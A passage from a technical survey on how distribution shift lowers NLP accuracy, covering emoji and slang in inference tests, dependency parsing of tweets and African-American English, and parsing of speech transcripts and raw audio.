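| ELECTRA-small, SNLI | 89.1 | 88.0 | 80.9 | 80.2 | 75.9 |
| RoBERTa-large, SNLI | 93.1 | 92.8 | 85.1 | 89.8 | 82.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini, SNLI | 87.9 | 87.3 | 83.0 | 86.3 | 81.6 |
| ELECTRA-small, MultiNLI | 81.5 | 80.8 | 81.0 | 75.5 | 76.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, MultiNLI | 90.6 | 90.1 | 89.8 | 87.6 | 88.0 |

Slang hardly affected ELECTRA's accuracy. WordPiece could build all the slang words from its pieces, so the model received no unknown tokens. In the emoji version, 93.6% of the SNLI pairs contained at least one unknown token, with an average of 2.9 per pair. A sentence like "A man is running in the park" could lose "man", "running" and "park", leaving the model little information to reason from.

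RoBERTa never received an unknown token, yet it lost 8.0 points on emoji, almost exactly as much as ELECTRA. Aluguvelly attributes this to fragmentation, since the average number of pieces per word rose from 1.15 to 1.35. The models differed more on filler phrases, where ELECTRA lost 8.9 points and RoBERTa lost 3.4. Both tokenizers can represent these phrases, so the difference must arise after tokenization. Aluguvelly suggests that RoBERTa's pretraining text contained more informal writing. This is plausible, but RoBERTa is also 25 times larger, which could explain the difference too.

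The direction of the errors fits this account. With filler added, ELECTRA labelled 14% of the true entailments as contradictions, compared with 4% in the emoji version. For example, it labelled the hypothesis "boys play football deadass" a contradiction of a premise describing two boys playing football, as if "deadass" had added a new claim.

On MultiNLI, emoji lowered both models' accuracy by less than a point. Image captions mention men, dogs and parks, which have emoji, much more often than government documents do, so the 8-point loss is partly due to the subject matter of captions. Filler lowered ELECTRA's accuracy by 6 points even on MultiNLI, because the rule adds a phrase to every hypothesis, whatever its subject.

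### Why emoji and filler need different remedies

Aluguvelly tried two remedies. *Preprocessing* reverses the alterations before the text reaches the tokenizer: it turns emoji back into words, expands slang and deletes filler. *Augmented training* leaves the test text alone and adds altered copies of about half the training pairs, with their original answers. The scores on SNLI were:

| Model | Remedy | Emoji | Filler |
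|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small | none | 80.9 | 80.2 |
| ELECTRA-small | preprocessing | 88.7 | 82.4 |
| ELECTRA-small | augmented training | 84.7 | 89.4 |
| ELECTRA-small | both | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | none | 85.1 | 89.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | preprocessing | 92.7 | 90.6 |
| RoBERTa-large | augmented training | 92.7 | 92.9 |
| RoBERTa-large | both | 92.9 | 92.9 |

For ELECTRA, preprocessing recovers nearly all the accuracy lost to emoji. Augmented training recovers about half, because the emoji for a man and a dog both become the same unknown token, and no number of examples can teach the model to tell them apart. At best, it learns to make better use of the remaining words. Filler phrases such as "deadass" do reach the model intact, but it lacks examples in which they leave the answer unchanged. Augmented training supplies those examples.

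RoBERTa scores 92.7 on SNLI with emoji under either preprocessing or augmented training, although Aluguvelly writes that preprocessing works better for both models. The tie supports the underlying explanation rather well. Byte-level pieces keep different emoji distinct, so RoBERTa can learn what they stand for. The tie also casts doubt on fragmentation as the cause of RoBERTa's loss, because the model with augmented training received the same fragments and scored within a quarter of a point of its result on clean text. Most of the 8-point loss probably occurred because RoBERTa's inference training had contained no emoji.

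The filler scores for preprocessing are harder to explain. Aluguvelly reports that the filter removed every filler phrase, which should have restored the original hypotheses and a score of about 89, yet ELECTRA reached only 82.4. Aluguvelly attributes the gap to filters missing phrases that are not on their list, but this test used only listed phrases, so the gap must have another cause. The models with augmented training were also trained on the same nine phrases, so the experiment doesn't test how they would handle other fillers.

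With both the preprocessing and the extra training, ELECTRA scored 88.9 on the combined version, up from 75.9, and its score on clean text did not drop. GPT-4o-mini, which had neither, scored 7 points lower on the combined version.

All these figures come from text in which rules made changes wherever they applied, but people seldom replace every noun with an emoji. In Tweebank v2, a collection of annotated tweets described below, emoticons with a grammatical role in the sentence make up 0.25% of the tokens, and those without one make up 0.95%. Aluguvelly regards the measured losses as probably an upper bound. That seems right for these changes, but real messages also contain misspellings, several emoji in a row and missing words, which the rules did not produce.

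The rules may also have changed some of the correct answers. "Man" and "boy" can become the same emoji, which removes any contradiction between them. Such pairs must be rare, because preprocessing always turns that emoji into "man" and still brings ELECTRA within half a point of its clean score. Aluguvelly's glossary defines "lowkey" as "kind of, somewhat", which arguably weakens a statement. No human readers checked whether the original answers still held.

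### A newspaper parser on tweets

A parser has to find a head for every word, so it has many more chances to go wrong than an inference model, which gives one answer per pair of sentences. Foster, Çetinoğlu and colleagues (2011) ran an early test on tweets in *#hardtoparse*. They collected tweets from 2009, split them by hand into 519 sentences and replaced user names and links with "Username" and "Urlname". They used the Malt parser and a separate tagger, both trained on the *Wall Street Journal*. The table gives the results for the 269 sentences they analysed in detail.

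| Test text | Words not in the training data | Tagging accuracy | LAS with the tagger's tags | LAS with gold tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Wall Street Journal* | 2.8% | 96.3% | 88.0 | 90.0 |
| Tweets | 16.6% | 84.1% | 67.3 | 78.3 |

The parser scored 20.7 points lower on tweets than on the newspaper text when it used the tagger's output, and 11.6 points lower when it used gold tags. Tagging errors therefore account for about 9 points of the loss. The rest comes from the syntax of tweets and from words that were not in the parser's training data.

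The tweet "i heart beltran" shows how tagging errors lead to parsing errors. The tagger had learned from edited text, in which the pronoun is always a capital "I", and it tagged "i" as a foreign word. It tagged "heart" and the baseball player's name as ordinary nouns. With no word tagged as a verb, the parser made "beltran" the main word and attached "i" and "heart" to it as modifiers, so the whole tree was wrong. The tagger also mistook ordinary words for names in tweets that copied headlines, where every word starts with a capital. The researchers accidentally caused some errors themselves, because the tagger got their placeholder "Username" wrong 19 times out of 43.

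In *From News to Comment* (2011), the same researchers compared tweets with posts from a football forum. Malt scored 76.1 on the forum and 67.3 on the tweets, even though the forum sentences were longer (17.7 words on average, compared with 11.1) and longer sentences are usually harder to parse. Gold tags raised the scores to 80.4 and 78.3. This narrowed the gap from 8.8 points to 2.1, so tagging errors account for about three quarters of the original gap.

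Many parsers built on pretrained encoders no longer use a separate tagger, so tagging errors caused by strange spellings are a less important source of wrong parse trees today. Dividing tweets into sentences has been a longer-lasting problem. Foster and colleagues did this by hand, and ended by asking whether it makes sense to speak of sentences on Twitter at all.

### How Tweebank v2 annotates a tweet

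Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Parsing Tweets into Universal Dependencies*, avoided having to split tweets into sentences by giving each tweet a single tree, however many sentences it contains. Their treebank, Tweebank v2, has 3,550 English tweets with 55,607 tokens. The Universal Dependencies guidelines already covered some of the loose syntax in tweets. If the writer leaves out the subject, the tree has no subject link. If two sentences follow each other without punctuation, the main word of the second depends on the main word of the first, with the label *parataxis*.

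Hashtags, user names, links and retweet markers needed new rules, because they often stand outside the grammar of the sentence. Here is an invented retweet, annotated according to those rules:

| Token | Tag | Head | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT | other | want | discourse |
| @sam | other | RT | discourse |
| : | punctuation | RT | punct |
| want | verb | root | root |
| the | determiner | one | det |
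| red | adjective | one | amod |
| one | noun | want | obj |
| #shoes | other | want | discourse |

One could also treat "RT" as the verb "retweet" with "@sam" as its object. Liu and colleagues decided against this because "RT" would then be the main word of every retweet, which wouldn't help a program find the main statement.

The right analysis of a hashtag, user name or link depends on the context. In "love my new #shoes", the hashtag is an ordinary noun and the object of "love". When a tweet addresses someone by user name, the name is a proper noun with the relation *vocative*. A link at the end of a tweet gets the relation *list*. In Tweebank v2, 7.6% of the tokens are emoticons, retweet markers, hashtags, links or cut-off words that play no part in the grammar, and another 2.1% are of the same types but do play a part. The training data of a parser trained on newspapers contains no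 examples of either use.

Splitting a tweet into words also takes more than cutting at spaces. The asterisk in "4\*3" is a separate token, but the one in "sh\*t" replaces a letter and stays part of the word. Universal Dependencies (UD) splits contractions, so "its gonna be" becomes "it", "s", "gon", "na", "be". Abbreviations stay whole and take the tag of their main word, so "idc" ("I don't care") is tagged as a verb.

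Treebanks can differ in how they label hashtags and links. Tweebank v2 labels topical hashtags *discourse* and links *list*, while an Italian Twitter treebank from 2017 uses *parataxis* and *dep*. Because of this concept shift, a parser trained under one treebank's rules and scored under the other's would have a lower labeled attachment score (LAS) even if it attached every hashtag to the right word. *Treebanking User-Generated Content* (2020) proposed unified recommendations for annotating such text.

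To build the treebank, 18 researchers annotated 1,050 tweets in one day. Liu and colleagues trained a parser on these tweets, ran it on 2,500 new ones and corrected its output by hand. Annotators disagreed about the head or label of roughly one word in six, so a perfect score on this test would be impossible to interpret.

### Parsing scores on Tweebank v2

Liu and colleagues trained several parsers on Tweebank v2 together with the English Web Treebank, a UD treebank of blogs, emails, reviews and other web text. For the results in the next table, the parsers received the correct word boundaries and automatically assigned part-of-speech tags.

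| Parser | UAS | LAS | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| One transition-based parser | 80.2 | 75.7 | 2,300 |
| Biaffine parser | 81.8 | 77.7 | 1,700 |
| Ensemble of 20 transition-based parsers | 83.4 | 79.4 | 200 |
| Distilled parser | 82.1 | 77.9 | 2,300 |

The *ensemble* consists of 20 copies of the same parser, each trained from different random starting values. At every step, it averages the copies' probabilities for the next action. A single copy's score varies between training runs, and the best and worst of several runs were 1.4 points apart on the development data. Averaging reduces this variation but takes 20 times the computation.

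*Distillation* trains one parser to imitate all 20. Let p(a | s) be the ensemble's probability for action a in state s, q(a | s) the new parser's probability, and a\* the action that leads to the gold tree. Training minimises

α × Σ −p(a | s) log q(a | s) + (1 − α) × Σ −log q(a\* | s)

where the first sum runs over all states and actions, the second over all states, and α sets the balance between the two. Suppose an ambiguous tweet leads the ensemble to give *shift* a probability of 60% and *left-arc* 40%. Ordinary training rewards only the annotator's choice, which may be an error or one of two defensible readings. The distilled parser learns the odds as well.

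The distilled parser scored 77.8 with α at 0.9. Setting α to 1 removes the gold trees from the formula, so training no longer has to follow the gold sequence of actions. Liu and colleagues could then train the parser on new states reached through the ensemble's choices, including states that follow a mistake. This version scored the 77.9 in the table. It recovered more than half of the ensemble's advantage over a single parser and ran just as fast as one.

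In real use nobody supplies the word boundaries. Starting from raw tweets, the full pipeline scored 74.0, almost 4 points lower, although its tokenizer had an F-measure of 98.3. A few wrong boundaries can lower the score this much because each one affects several links. If the tokenizer fails to split "its", both "it" and "s" count as wrong, and so does every word that should have attached to either of them.

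Pretrained encoders improved these scores, but unevenly at first. Jiang, Hua and colleagues (2022), in *Annotating the Tweebank Corpus on Named Entity Recognition and Building NLP Models*, reached 79.4 with a multilingual encoder, level with the 20-parser ensemble. They scored only 71.7 with BERTweet, an encoder pretrained on English tweets (Nguyen, Vu and Nguyen, 2020, *BERTweet*). The encoder was probably not the cause, because in Jiang and colleagues' tagging tests BERTweet scored 95.2% with one software package and 87.6% with the package they used for parsing.

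A later parser, SuPar-BERTweet, adds a biaffine layer to the same encoder. HyperAI's *Dependency Parsing On Tweebank*, an online table of results, lists it at 87.2 UAS and 83.4 LAS, 4 points above the ensemble. Pretraining on tweets may not be the only way to reach this accuracy, since the parser's developers got 83.2 LAS with DeBERTa, a newer general-purpose encoder.

The developers also ran a comparison that separates distribution shift from difficulty. They built the same kind of parser on the smaller RoBERTa-base model and trained one version on the English Web Treebank and another on Tweebank v2.

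| Training treebank | LAS on the Web Treebank | LAS on Tweebank v2 |
|---|---|---|
| English Web Treebank | 89.6 | 61.5 |
| Tweebank v2 | not given | 81.4 |

The source drop, from 89.6 to 61.5, is 28.1 points. The target drop, the difference between the two parsers on tweets, is 19.9 points, even though the Web Treebank is several times larger than the tweet treebank. So about 70% of the source drop comes from training on the wrong data, whereas Calderon and colleagues had found that the source drop often reflects little more than hard text. Part of the 19.9 points must come from the special rules for hashtags, links and retweets, which a parser can learn only from a treebank that follows them, even if the tweets themselves are easy to parse.

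### African-American and mainstream English tweets

Average accuracy over all tweets can hide large differences between groups of writers. African-American English is a dialect with its own grammar and, on Twitter, its own spellings. *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016) reported that the parser SyntaxNet was 80.4% accurate on tweets in the English typical of white Americans and 64.0% accurate on tweets in African-American English.

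In *Twitter Universal Dependency Parsing for African-American and Mainstream American English*, Blodgett, Wei and O'Connor (2018) built a treebank to find out why. They drew on a large collection of tweets for which a statistical model had used census data and word use to estimate how strongly each tweet's language is associated with different demographic groups. They took 250 tweets with an estimated African-American share of at least 80% and 250 with an estimated white share of at least 80%. Because they selected tweets by language, the first 250 are tweets with many dialect features and do not represent everything that African Americans write.

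The experiments used two parsers trained on the English Web Treebank. One was UDPipe, a transition-based parser with its own tagger, and the other was a biaffine parser. In some versions the tags came from a tagger designed for Twitter, and the word vectors came from 60.8 million tweets. The synthetic data consisted of treebank sentences altered by rule, for example by adding an emoji, deleting a form of "be" or changing "going to" to "finna".

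| Parser | LAS, African-American | LAS, white | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDPipe, own tagger | 43.0 | 57.0 | 14.0 |
| UDPipe, own tagger, Twitter vectors | 45.5 | 61.2 | 15.7 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger | 50.2 | 56.1 | 5.9 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger and vectors | 54.1 | 62.5 | 8.4 |
| UDPipe, Twitter tagger and vectors, synthetic data | 59.9 | 68.1 | 8.2 |
| Biaffine, Twitter tagger, general vectors | 56.1 | 67.7 | 11.6 |
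| Biaffine, Twitter tagger and vectors, synthetic data | 59.9 | 70.8 | 10.9 |

Every version did worse on the African-American tweets, by between 5.9 and 15.7 points. Changing the tagger raised accuracy on those tweets by 7 points but did not improve it on the others, which fits what Foster and colleagues had found about tagging errors. In UDPipe, Twitter vectors raised accuracy for both groups but widened the gap, because the white-associated tweets gained more. Someone who wants to count opinions fairly across groups might therefore prefer a parser with a lower average score but a smaller gap.

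Blodgett and colleagues then counted how often UDPipe correctly analysed particular dialect features, none of which occurred in the other 250 tweets:

| Feature | Instances | Correct, own tagger | Correct, Twitter tagger | Correct, Twitter tagger and vectors, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spellings such as "dat" (that) or "iont" (I don't) | 80 | 13 | 49 | 46 |
| Dropped "is" or "are" | 44 | 24 | 31 | 30 |
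| Habitual "be" | 10 | 5 | 8 | 9 |

A dropped verb, as in "MY bestfrienddd mad at me tho", hardly changes the UD tree. UD makes "mad" the main word and "bestfrienddd" its subject, and "is" would only have been one more dependent of "mad". But "is" also marks where the subject ends and the predicate begins, and without it the parser can attach the subject to the wrong word. In "He claim he in love llh", it attached the second "he" to "llh", an abbreviation for laughter. Habitual "be" marks something that happens regularly, as in "fees be looking". The parser has to attach "be" to "looking" as an auxiliary, although mainstream English never uses the bare form that way.

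The synthetic data included sentences with such deletions, but it did not appear to help UDPipe analyse them. UDPipe analysed 30 of the 44 dropped verbs correctly with the synthetic data and 31 with only the Twitter tagger, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few cases.

These features directly explain only a small part of the gap. The 500 tweets have 5,951 scored links. If each half has about 3,000, a gap of 14 points means about 420 extra errors in the African-American half. With its own tagger, UDPipe made 92 errors on the features in the table, about a fifth of that number. Some of the others will be knock-on errors on neighbouring words. Unlisted spellings probably also matter, since 18.0% of the tokens in the African-American tweets were missing from a standard dictionary, compared with 10.7% in the other half. The widest gap for any relation in UDPipe's best version was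 about 30 points, for compounds such as "morning flight", which are not a dialect feature.

Pretraining on raw tweets seems to close most of the gap. SuPar-BERTweet's developers trained parsers on Tweebank v2 and tested them on the same 500 tweets. With RoBERTa as the encoder, LAS was 75.5 on the white-associated tweets and 67.5 on the African-American ones. With BERTweet, the scores were 78.1 and 76.6. Both parsers learned from the same trees, so the reduction in the gap from 8 points to 1.5 came from the encoder. Nguyen and colleagues had pretrained BERTweet using RoBERTa's procedure, so the difference most likely comes from the pretraining text.

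## Speech transcripts: missing sentence boundaries, long units and recognition errors

The writer of a tweet chooses its spelling and punctuation, but in a speech transcript these come from a transcriber or speech recogniser. Many transcripts have no full stops, commas or capitals, so a parser trained on edited text lacks signals that appeared in nearly every sentence of its treebank.

### Speech units and turns

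The full stop is the hardest of these to replace, because conversation has no agreed equivalent of the written sentence. Researchers instead divide transcripts into *speech units*. *Parsing transcripts of speech* (Caines, McCarthy and Buttery, 2017) describes a speech unit as a string of words that usually belong together in syntax, meaning, prosody (the pitch, loudness and timing of speech) or some combination of these. The criteria can give different boundaries, so annotators can reasonably disagree.

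A *turn*, everything one person says before someone else takes over, is easier to identify but often contains several units. Switchboard, a corpus of telephone conversations, has about 60,100 turns with an average of 1.82 units each, and 35,800 of them contain only one unit (Nielsen, Goldwater and Steedman, 2023, *Prosodic features improve sentence segmentation and parsing*).

Listeners can hear many of the sentence boundaries, but a plain transcript preserves only the words. *Prosody-Based Automatic Segmentation of Speech into Sentences and Topics* (Shriberg, Stolcke and colleagues, 2000) reports that pauses and pitch are good clues to where a sentence ends in news broadcasts. In conversation, pauses, the length of sounds and the words themselves are more useful.

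### How a wrong boundary produces wrong heads

Suppose a caller says "I called Anna was out", meaning "I called. Anna was out." Under the UD guidelines, "called" is the main word of the first unit and "out" is the main word of the second, with "Anna" as its subject. The table gives one plausible result for each way of dividing the words.

| Division | Head of "Anna" | Head of "out" | UAS |
|---|---|---|---|
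| I called / Anna was out | out | root | 100% |
| I called Anna / was out | called | root | 80% |
| I called Anna was out | called | called | 60% |

Even a perfect parser makes errors when the sentence boundaries are wrong. A parse tree has only one main word, so when two units run together, at least one of their main words gets the wrong head. When a boundary is placed inside a unit, it separates at least one word from its head.

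Nielsen and colleagues measured how missing sentence boundaries affect parsing accuracy on Switchboard, using a phrase-structure parser trained on the same corpus. One version received text already divided into the correct units, a second received whole turns and found units and phrases together, and a third found the units first and then parsed each one. The scores are F-measures for phrases.

| Input | Correct units given | Units and phrases together | Units first, then phrases |
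|---|---|---|---|
| Words only | 90.3 | 86.0 | 84.7 |
| Words and prosody | 90.7 | 86.6 | 85.6 |

With only words as input, having to find the units lowers the score by 4.3 points in the joint version and 5.6 in the two-step version. The loss is probably larger on turns with several units, since more than half of all turns have no internal boundary to find.

Prosody recovers only 0.5 and 0.9 of those points. Nielsen, Steedman and Goldwater (2021) had earlier reported in *Prosodic segmentation for parsing spoken dialogue* that prosody fully made up for the missing boundaries, with 90.8 on whole turns and 90.7 on given units. The later figures don't support that. However, tests on Switchboard may understate how much prosody helps. Tran, Toshniwal and colleagues (2017) point out in *Parsing Speech* that the original transcripts contained errors and that the treebank's annotators worked from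 them without the audio. The sound can therefore contradict the gold tree.

A parser can produce better trees even when it finds boundaries less accurately. With prosody, the joint version parsed better than the two-step version, although its F-measure for boundaries was lower (72.9 against 77.4). Nielsen and colleagues attribute this to the kind of mistake each version makes. The two-step version tends to miss boundaries and then build a large phrase across two units, with further wrong phrases inside it. The joint version tends to add boundaries by leaving small pieces unattached, which makes fewer phrases wrong.

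### Telephone speech and three kinds of writing

Caines and colleagues found a large loss of accuracy even when they gave the parser the correct units. They ran Stanford CoreNLP, a widely used toolkit whose parser was trained mostly on newspaper text, on Switchboard and on three English treebanks from Universal Dependencies. The parser had no pretrained encoder, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

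| Corpus | Units | Words | UAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switchboard (telephone speech) | 102,900 | 766,560 | 54.0 |
| English Web Treebank | 14,545 | 218,159 | 74.4 |
| LinES (novels) | 3,650 | 64,188 | 75.8 |
| Learner essays | 5,124 | 96,180 | 84.5 |

The parser found the right head for just over half of the words in telephone speech, 20.4 points below its score on web text. Unfamiliar words caused many of the errors on tweets but are a less likely cause here. The three written corpora together contain 27,126 different words, while samples of the same size from Switchboard contain 11,326 on average. But some of the most common words in Switchboard are rare in newspapers. "Uh" is the ninth most frequent word, and "you know" is the most frequent pair.

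### Why short units hide part of the loss

Caines and colleagues also grouped the units by length, leaving out the few longer than 80 words. The next table gives each group's average UAS per unit and its share of all units. The last row combines four of their groups.

| Length in words | UAS, speech | Share, speech | UAS, web text | Share, web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 75.3 | 74.5% | 75.9 | 41.3% |
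| 11–20 | 50.6 | 18.9% | 76.2 | 32.2% |
| 21–30 | 48.9 | 4.8% | 73.8 | 16.9% |
| 31–40 | 48.0 | 1.3% | 73.1 | 6.5% |
| 41–80 | 47.6 | 0.5% | 72.5 | 3.1% |

The parser does as well on speech as on web text for units of up to ten words, but 25.6 points worse on speech for units of 11 to 20 words. Three quarters of the speech units are in the shorter, easier group, which raises the speech average. Weighting each group's score by its share of units gives an average of 68.9 for speech and 75.4 for web text, a gap of only 6.5 points.

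To compare the two at equal lengths, keep the scores for speech but use the shares for web text:

0.413 × 75.3 + 0.322 × 50.6 + 0.169 × 48.9 + 0.065 × 48.0 + 0.031 × 47.6 ≈ 60.3

Without the short units, the gap is 15.1 points, more than twice as large as with them. The overall score of 54.0 is lower than either average for speech because it counts every word once, which gives long units more weight.

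Caines and colleagues conclude that accuracy declines faster with length in speech than in writing, but nearly all of that difference arises between the first two rows. From the 11–20 group to the 71–80 group, speech loses 5.9 points and web text loses 7.8. Length itself can't be the main problem, or the gap would keep growing.

The first row may be the unusual one because it includes one-word units. "Yeah" and "uh-huh" are among the 20 most frequent words in Switchboard, and a one-word unit has only one possible tree. Honnibal and Johnson (2014), in *Joint Incremental Disfluency Detection and Dependency Parsing*, left one-word sentences out of their experiments for this reason. Without one-word units, the parser's score on short speech units would probably be lower too.

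### Different rules for heads

Part of the 20.4-point gap may come from the gold annotation. Caines and colleagues used Switchboard dependency trees supplied by Honnibal and Johnson, who had converted them from phrase-structure trees with a 2013 version of the Stanford converter. That version follows older rules than UD. In "live in Boston", the older rules attach "in" to "live" and "Boston" to "in", whereas UD attaches "Boston" to "live" and "in" to "Boston". A parser that follows UD is therefore marked wrong on two heads in every such phrase, even when its UD analysis is correct.

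In the Switchboard trees, Caines and colleagues count 26,868 singular nouns per million words that depend on a preposition. The mismatch would change the heads of two words in each case, or 5.4% of all words, and plural nouns, names and pronouns would add more. Caines and colleagues do not state which rules CoreNLP's output followed, but its scores of 74 to 85 on the UD treebanks suggest that it followed UD. If so, roughly 5 points or more of the gap are due to concept shift. The mismatch would also lower scores more on long units than on short ones, since a unit like "yeah I think so" has no preposition.

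The results of retraining the parser are another reason to doubt the reference annotations. Caines and colleagues trained the Stanford Parser on the *Wall Street Journal* and Switchboard together, limiting units to 40 words in one version and 80 in the other. Both versions scored 62.4 on Switchboard, a gain of 8.4 points that came mostly from units longer than ten words. Scores on the written corpora rose by 0.2 to 0.4 points. Caines and colleagues do not mention holding back any of Switchboard for testing, so the parser may have been tested on some of the units it was trained on.

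Even with that possible advantage, a UAS of 62.4 is low. Honnibal and Johnson reached 90.5 with a parser trained on Switchboard and tested under the same rules for heads. They used a newer kind of parser and had removed the fillers and cut-off words from the transcripts, which must account for some of the 28-point difference, but probably not all of it.

### Segmentation, spelling and fillers in Slovenian

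In *Er ... well, it matters, right?*, Dobrovoljc and Martinc (2018) avoided mismatched rules by comparing a spoken and a written treebank of Slovenian that both follow UD. The spoken treebank has 29,488 tokens from broadcasts, lessons, meetings and private conversations, in lower case and without ordinary punctuation. They tested UDPipe and Stanford's biaffine parser. For the comparison below, which gives LAS, they trained the written models on only 20,000 tokens to match the size of the spoken treebank.

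| Test | UDPipe, speech | UDPipe, writing | Biaffine, speech | Biaffine, writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw text | 45.5 | 66.4 | 54.0 | 78.6 |
| Correct units, words and tags given | 69.1 | 84.2 | 72.5 | 89.6 |

On raw text, the program that detected unit boundaries had an F-measure of 20.4 on speech and 76.4 on writing. Dobrovoljc and Martinc attribute a large share of the parsing errors to poor boundary detection. But in the second row of their results, the parsers were given correct tags as well as correct boundaries, and the scores for writing also rose, by 11 to 18 points. The gap between speech and writing shrank by only 5.9 points for UDPipe and 7.5 for the biaffine parser, and these figures are a better estimate of the accuracy lost to missing boundaries.

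They then changed the transcripts one feature at a time, with the correct boundaries and tags supplied throughout:

| Version of the spoken treebank | UDPipe | Biaffine |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.1 | 72.5 |
| Split into separate clauses | 74.9 | 78.3 |
| Joined into whole turns | 63.9 | 68.1 |
| No fillers, repairs or gap marks | 71.5 | 74.8 |
| No fillers or discourse markers | 70.7 | 75.5 |
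| No marks for pauses, intonation or noises | 68.7 | 71.8 |
| Spelled as pronounced | 67.5 | 71.6 |

The choice of unit has the largest effect. LAS differs by more than 10 points between the shortest and longest units for both parsers. Removing fillers, repairs or discourse markers such as "well" raises LAS by 1.6 to 3 points. Spelling matters less than one might expect given that the Slovenian word for "I" has at least five spellings when transcribers write it as people pronounce it.

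These gains overstate the improvement in parsing, because each change altered the test text as well as the training text. The shorter units come from cutting utterances like "look at her she's still moaning" wherever the gold tree had a *parataxis* link between clauses. This makes the test easier, because the parser no longer has to find that link. A new transcript also has no gold tree to show where to cut. Deleting a repair makes the test easier too, because it removes words that the parser might have attached wrongly.

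The training data matter at least as much as the transcription. When trained only on the full written treebank, the biaffine parser scored 94.5 on writing and 62.1 on speech, a source drop of 32.4 points. When trained on the much smaller spoken treebank, it scored 72.5 on speech, so the target drop is 10.4 points, about a third of the source drop.

Bechet, Nasr and Favre (2014), in *Adapting dependency parsing to spontaneous speech for open domain spoken language understanding*, trained a parser on the French newspaper *Le Monde*. It scored 85.5 LAS on newspaper text and 58.3 on transcribed calls to the Paris transport authority's call centre. A parser trained on other calls from the same centre scored 83.9, so nearly all of the 27-point loss came from the wrong training data, a much larger share than for Slovenian. The calls have a narrow vocabulary and simple clauses, and the training set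 had 93,561 turns, while the Slovenian data had far fewer examples and much more varied speech. The French annotators also linked each disfluent word to the word before it, a rule the newspaper parser could not have learned from its training data.

### What recognition errors add

All the scores on speech so far come from transcripts made by people. A speech recogniser gets some words wrong, leaves some out and inserts others. The *word error rate* compares its output with a human transcript of N words:

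word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) ÷ N

To score a parser on such output, researchers first align the recognised words with the words spoken. Suppose someone says "I want the red one" and the recogniser produces "I want red wine". It has deleted "the" and replaced "one" with "wine", so the word error rate is 2 ÷ 5, or 40%. The parser can still attach "red" to "wine" and "wine" to "want". Both links match the gold tree once "wine" is aligned with "one", so only the missing "the" counts as an error and the UAS is 80%. The score depends on which words the recogniser misses. If it had missed "want" instead, "I" and "one" would also have lost their head, and the UAS could be no higher than 40%.

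In *Evaluation of Semantic Role Labeling and Dependency Parsing of Automatic Speech Recognition*, Favre, Bohnet and Hakkani-Tür (2010) separated the effects of wrong words and wrong sentence boundaries. They retrained Mate, the parser from Yu's experiments, on English broadcast transcripts without capitals or punctuation. The recogniser had a word error rate of 16%, and the scores are F-measures for labelled links.

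| Words | Boundaries | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Human transcript | correct | 84.9 |
| Recogniser | correct | 73.2 |
| Recogniser | automatic | 68.3 |

Speech recognition errors lowered the score by 11.7 points. Automatically placed sentence boundaries lowered it by another 4.9, although the program that placed them had an F-measure of only 52. When Favre and colleagues also required the words to match, so that "wine" for "one" would count as an error, the score with both kinds of error fell to 65.9.

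Across broadcasts, each extra point of word error rate went with a loss of about 1.5 points. The averages in the table give a smaller figure of about 0.7, from a loss of 11.7 points at a 16% error rate. Broadcasts that are hard to recognise probably also contain more unscripted speech, which would be harder to parse even from a perfect transcript.

A speech recogniser usually produces several possible transcripts, and a parser could help to choose among them. Tran and Ostendorf (2021), in *Assessing the Use of Prosody in Constituency Parsing of Imperfect Transcripts*, tried this on Switchboard with a parser that used prosody. The parser's choices brought 13–15% of the improvement that always choosing the best transcript would have brought. The word error rate hardly changed, but the chosen transcripts tended to be more grammatical because they restored small words such as articles.

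### Parsing straight from audio

A recogniser also discards the prosody that might have shown the parser where a phrase ends. *End-to-End Dependency Parsing of Spoken French* (Pupier, Coavoux and colleagues, 2022) therefore presents wav2tree, a parser that takes only the recording as input. A speech encoder, pretrained on raw audio, turns each short slice of sound into a vector. A recognition layer labels the slices with letters and spaces, and the spaces show where words begin and end. The system merges the slices of each word into one vector, and an ordinary parsing layer uses these vectors to find each word's head. All the parts are trained together, so parsing errors also change how the encoder represents the sound.

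Wav2tree reached a labeled attachment score (LAS) of 67.5 on Orféo, a large treebank of spoken French, against 66.2 for the better of two systems that transcribed first and parsed the text afterwards. Results varied widely between recordings. LAS was 85.7 for storytellers performing fairy tales, where the word error rate was 11%, and 47.6 for conversations at shop counters, where the word error rate was 54%. However, another parser had produced about 95% of Orféo's trees, so the scores partly measure agreement with that parser.

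*Growing Trees on Sounds* (Pupier, Coavoux and colleagues, 2024) tested only on manually annotated trees. The newest experiments, in *When Can You Prune Your Network?* (Kabra, Lecouteux and Coavoux, 2026), added a smaller French treebank called ParisStories, as well as Slovenian and Naija, an English-based creole spoken in Nigeria. The table combines results from both papers, and the last three rows show a simplified version of wav2tree. All parsing scores are LAS.

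| Treebank | Word error rate | Perfect transcript | Recognised transcript | Straight from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orféo (French) | 36% | 87.7 | 61.0 | 60.9 |
| Naija | 32% | 83.9 | 61.2 | 61.8 |
| Slovenian | 33% | 71.3 | 50.9 | 38.9 |
| ParisStories (French) | 38% | 71.9 | 48.7 | 53.3 |

With about one recognition error for every three words, LAS falls by 20 to 27 points regardless of language. Parsing from audio does not avoid this loss, since the system still has to recognise the words. ParisStories is the only dataset on which it clearly outperforms parsing recognised text, and on Slovenian it scores 12 points lower. Kabra and colleagues leave the reason open. A shortage of recordings can't be the whole explanation, because the Slovenian training set has 4.9 hours of speech and ParisStories only 1.3.

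Distribution shift also affects the recogniser. On Naija, it misrecognised 24.5% of the words that also appear in an English word list and 52.5% of the others. Kabra and colleagues attribute this to the encoder's pretraining, which included little speech in the languages related to Naija.

For English, Kando, Miyao and colleagues (2024), in *Textless Dependency Parsing by Labeled Sequence Prediction*, trained wav2tree on Switchboard and reached 79.8 LAS with a word error rate of 9.7%. The recogniser had an unusual advantage because its encoder had been pretrained on data that included Switchboard. They compared wav2tree with a simpler system that outputs each word with its tag, head position and relation, without first dividing the sound into words. The simpler system scored 75.7 LAS and was less accurate than wav2tree mainly on links between distant words.

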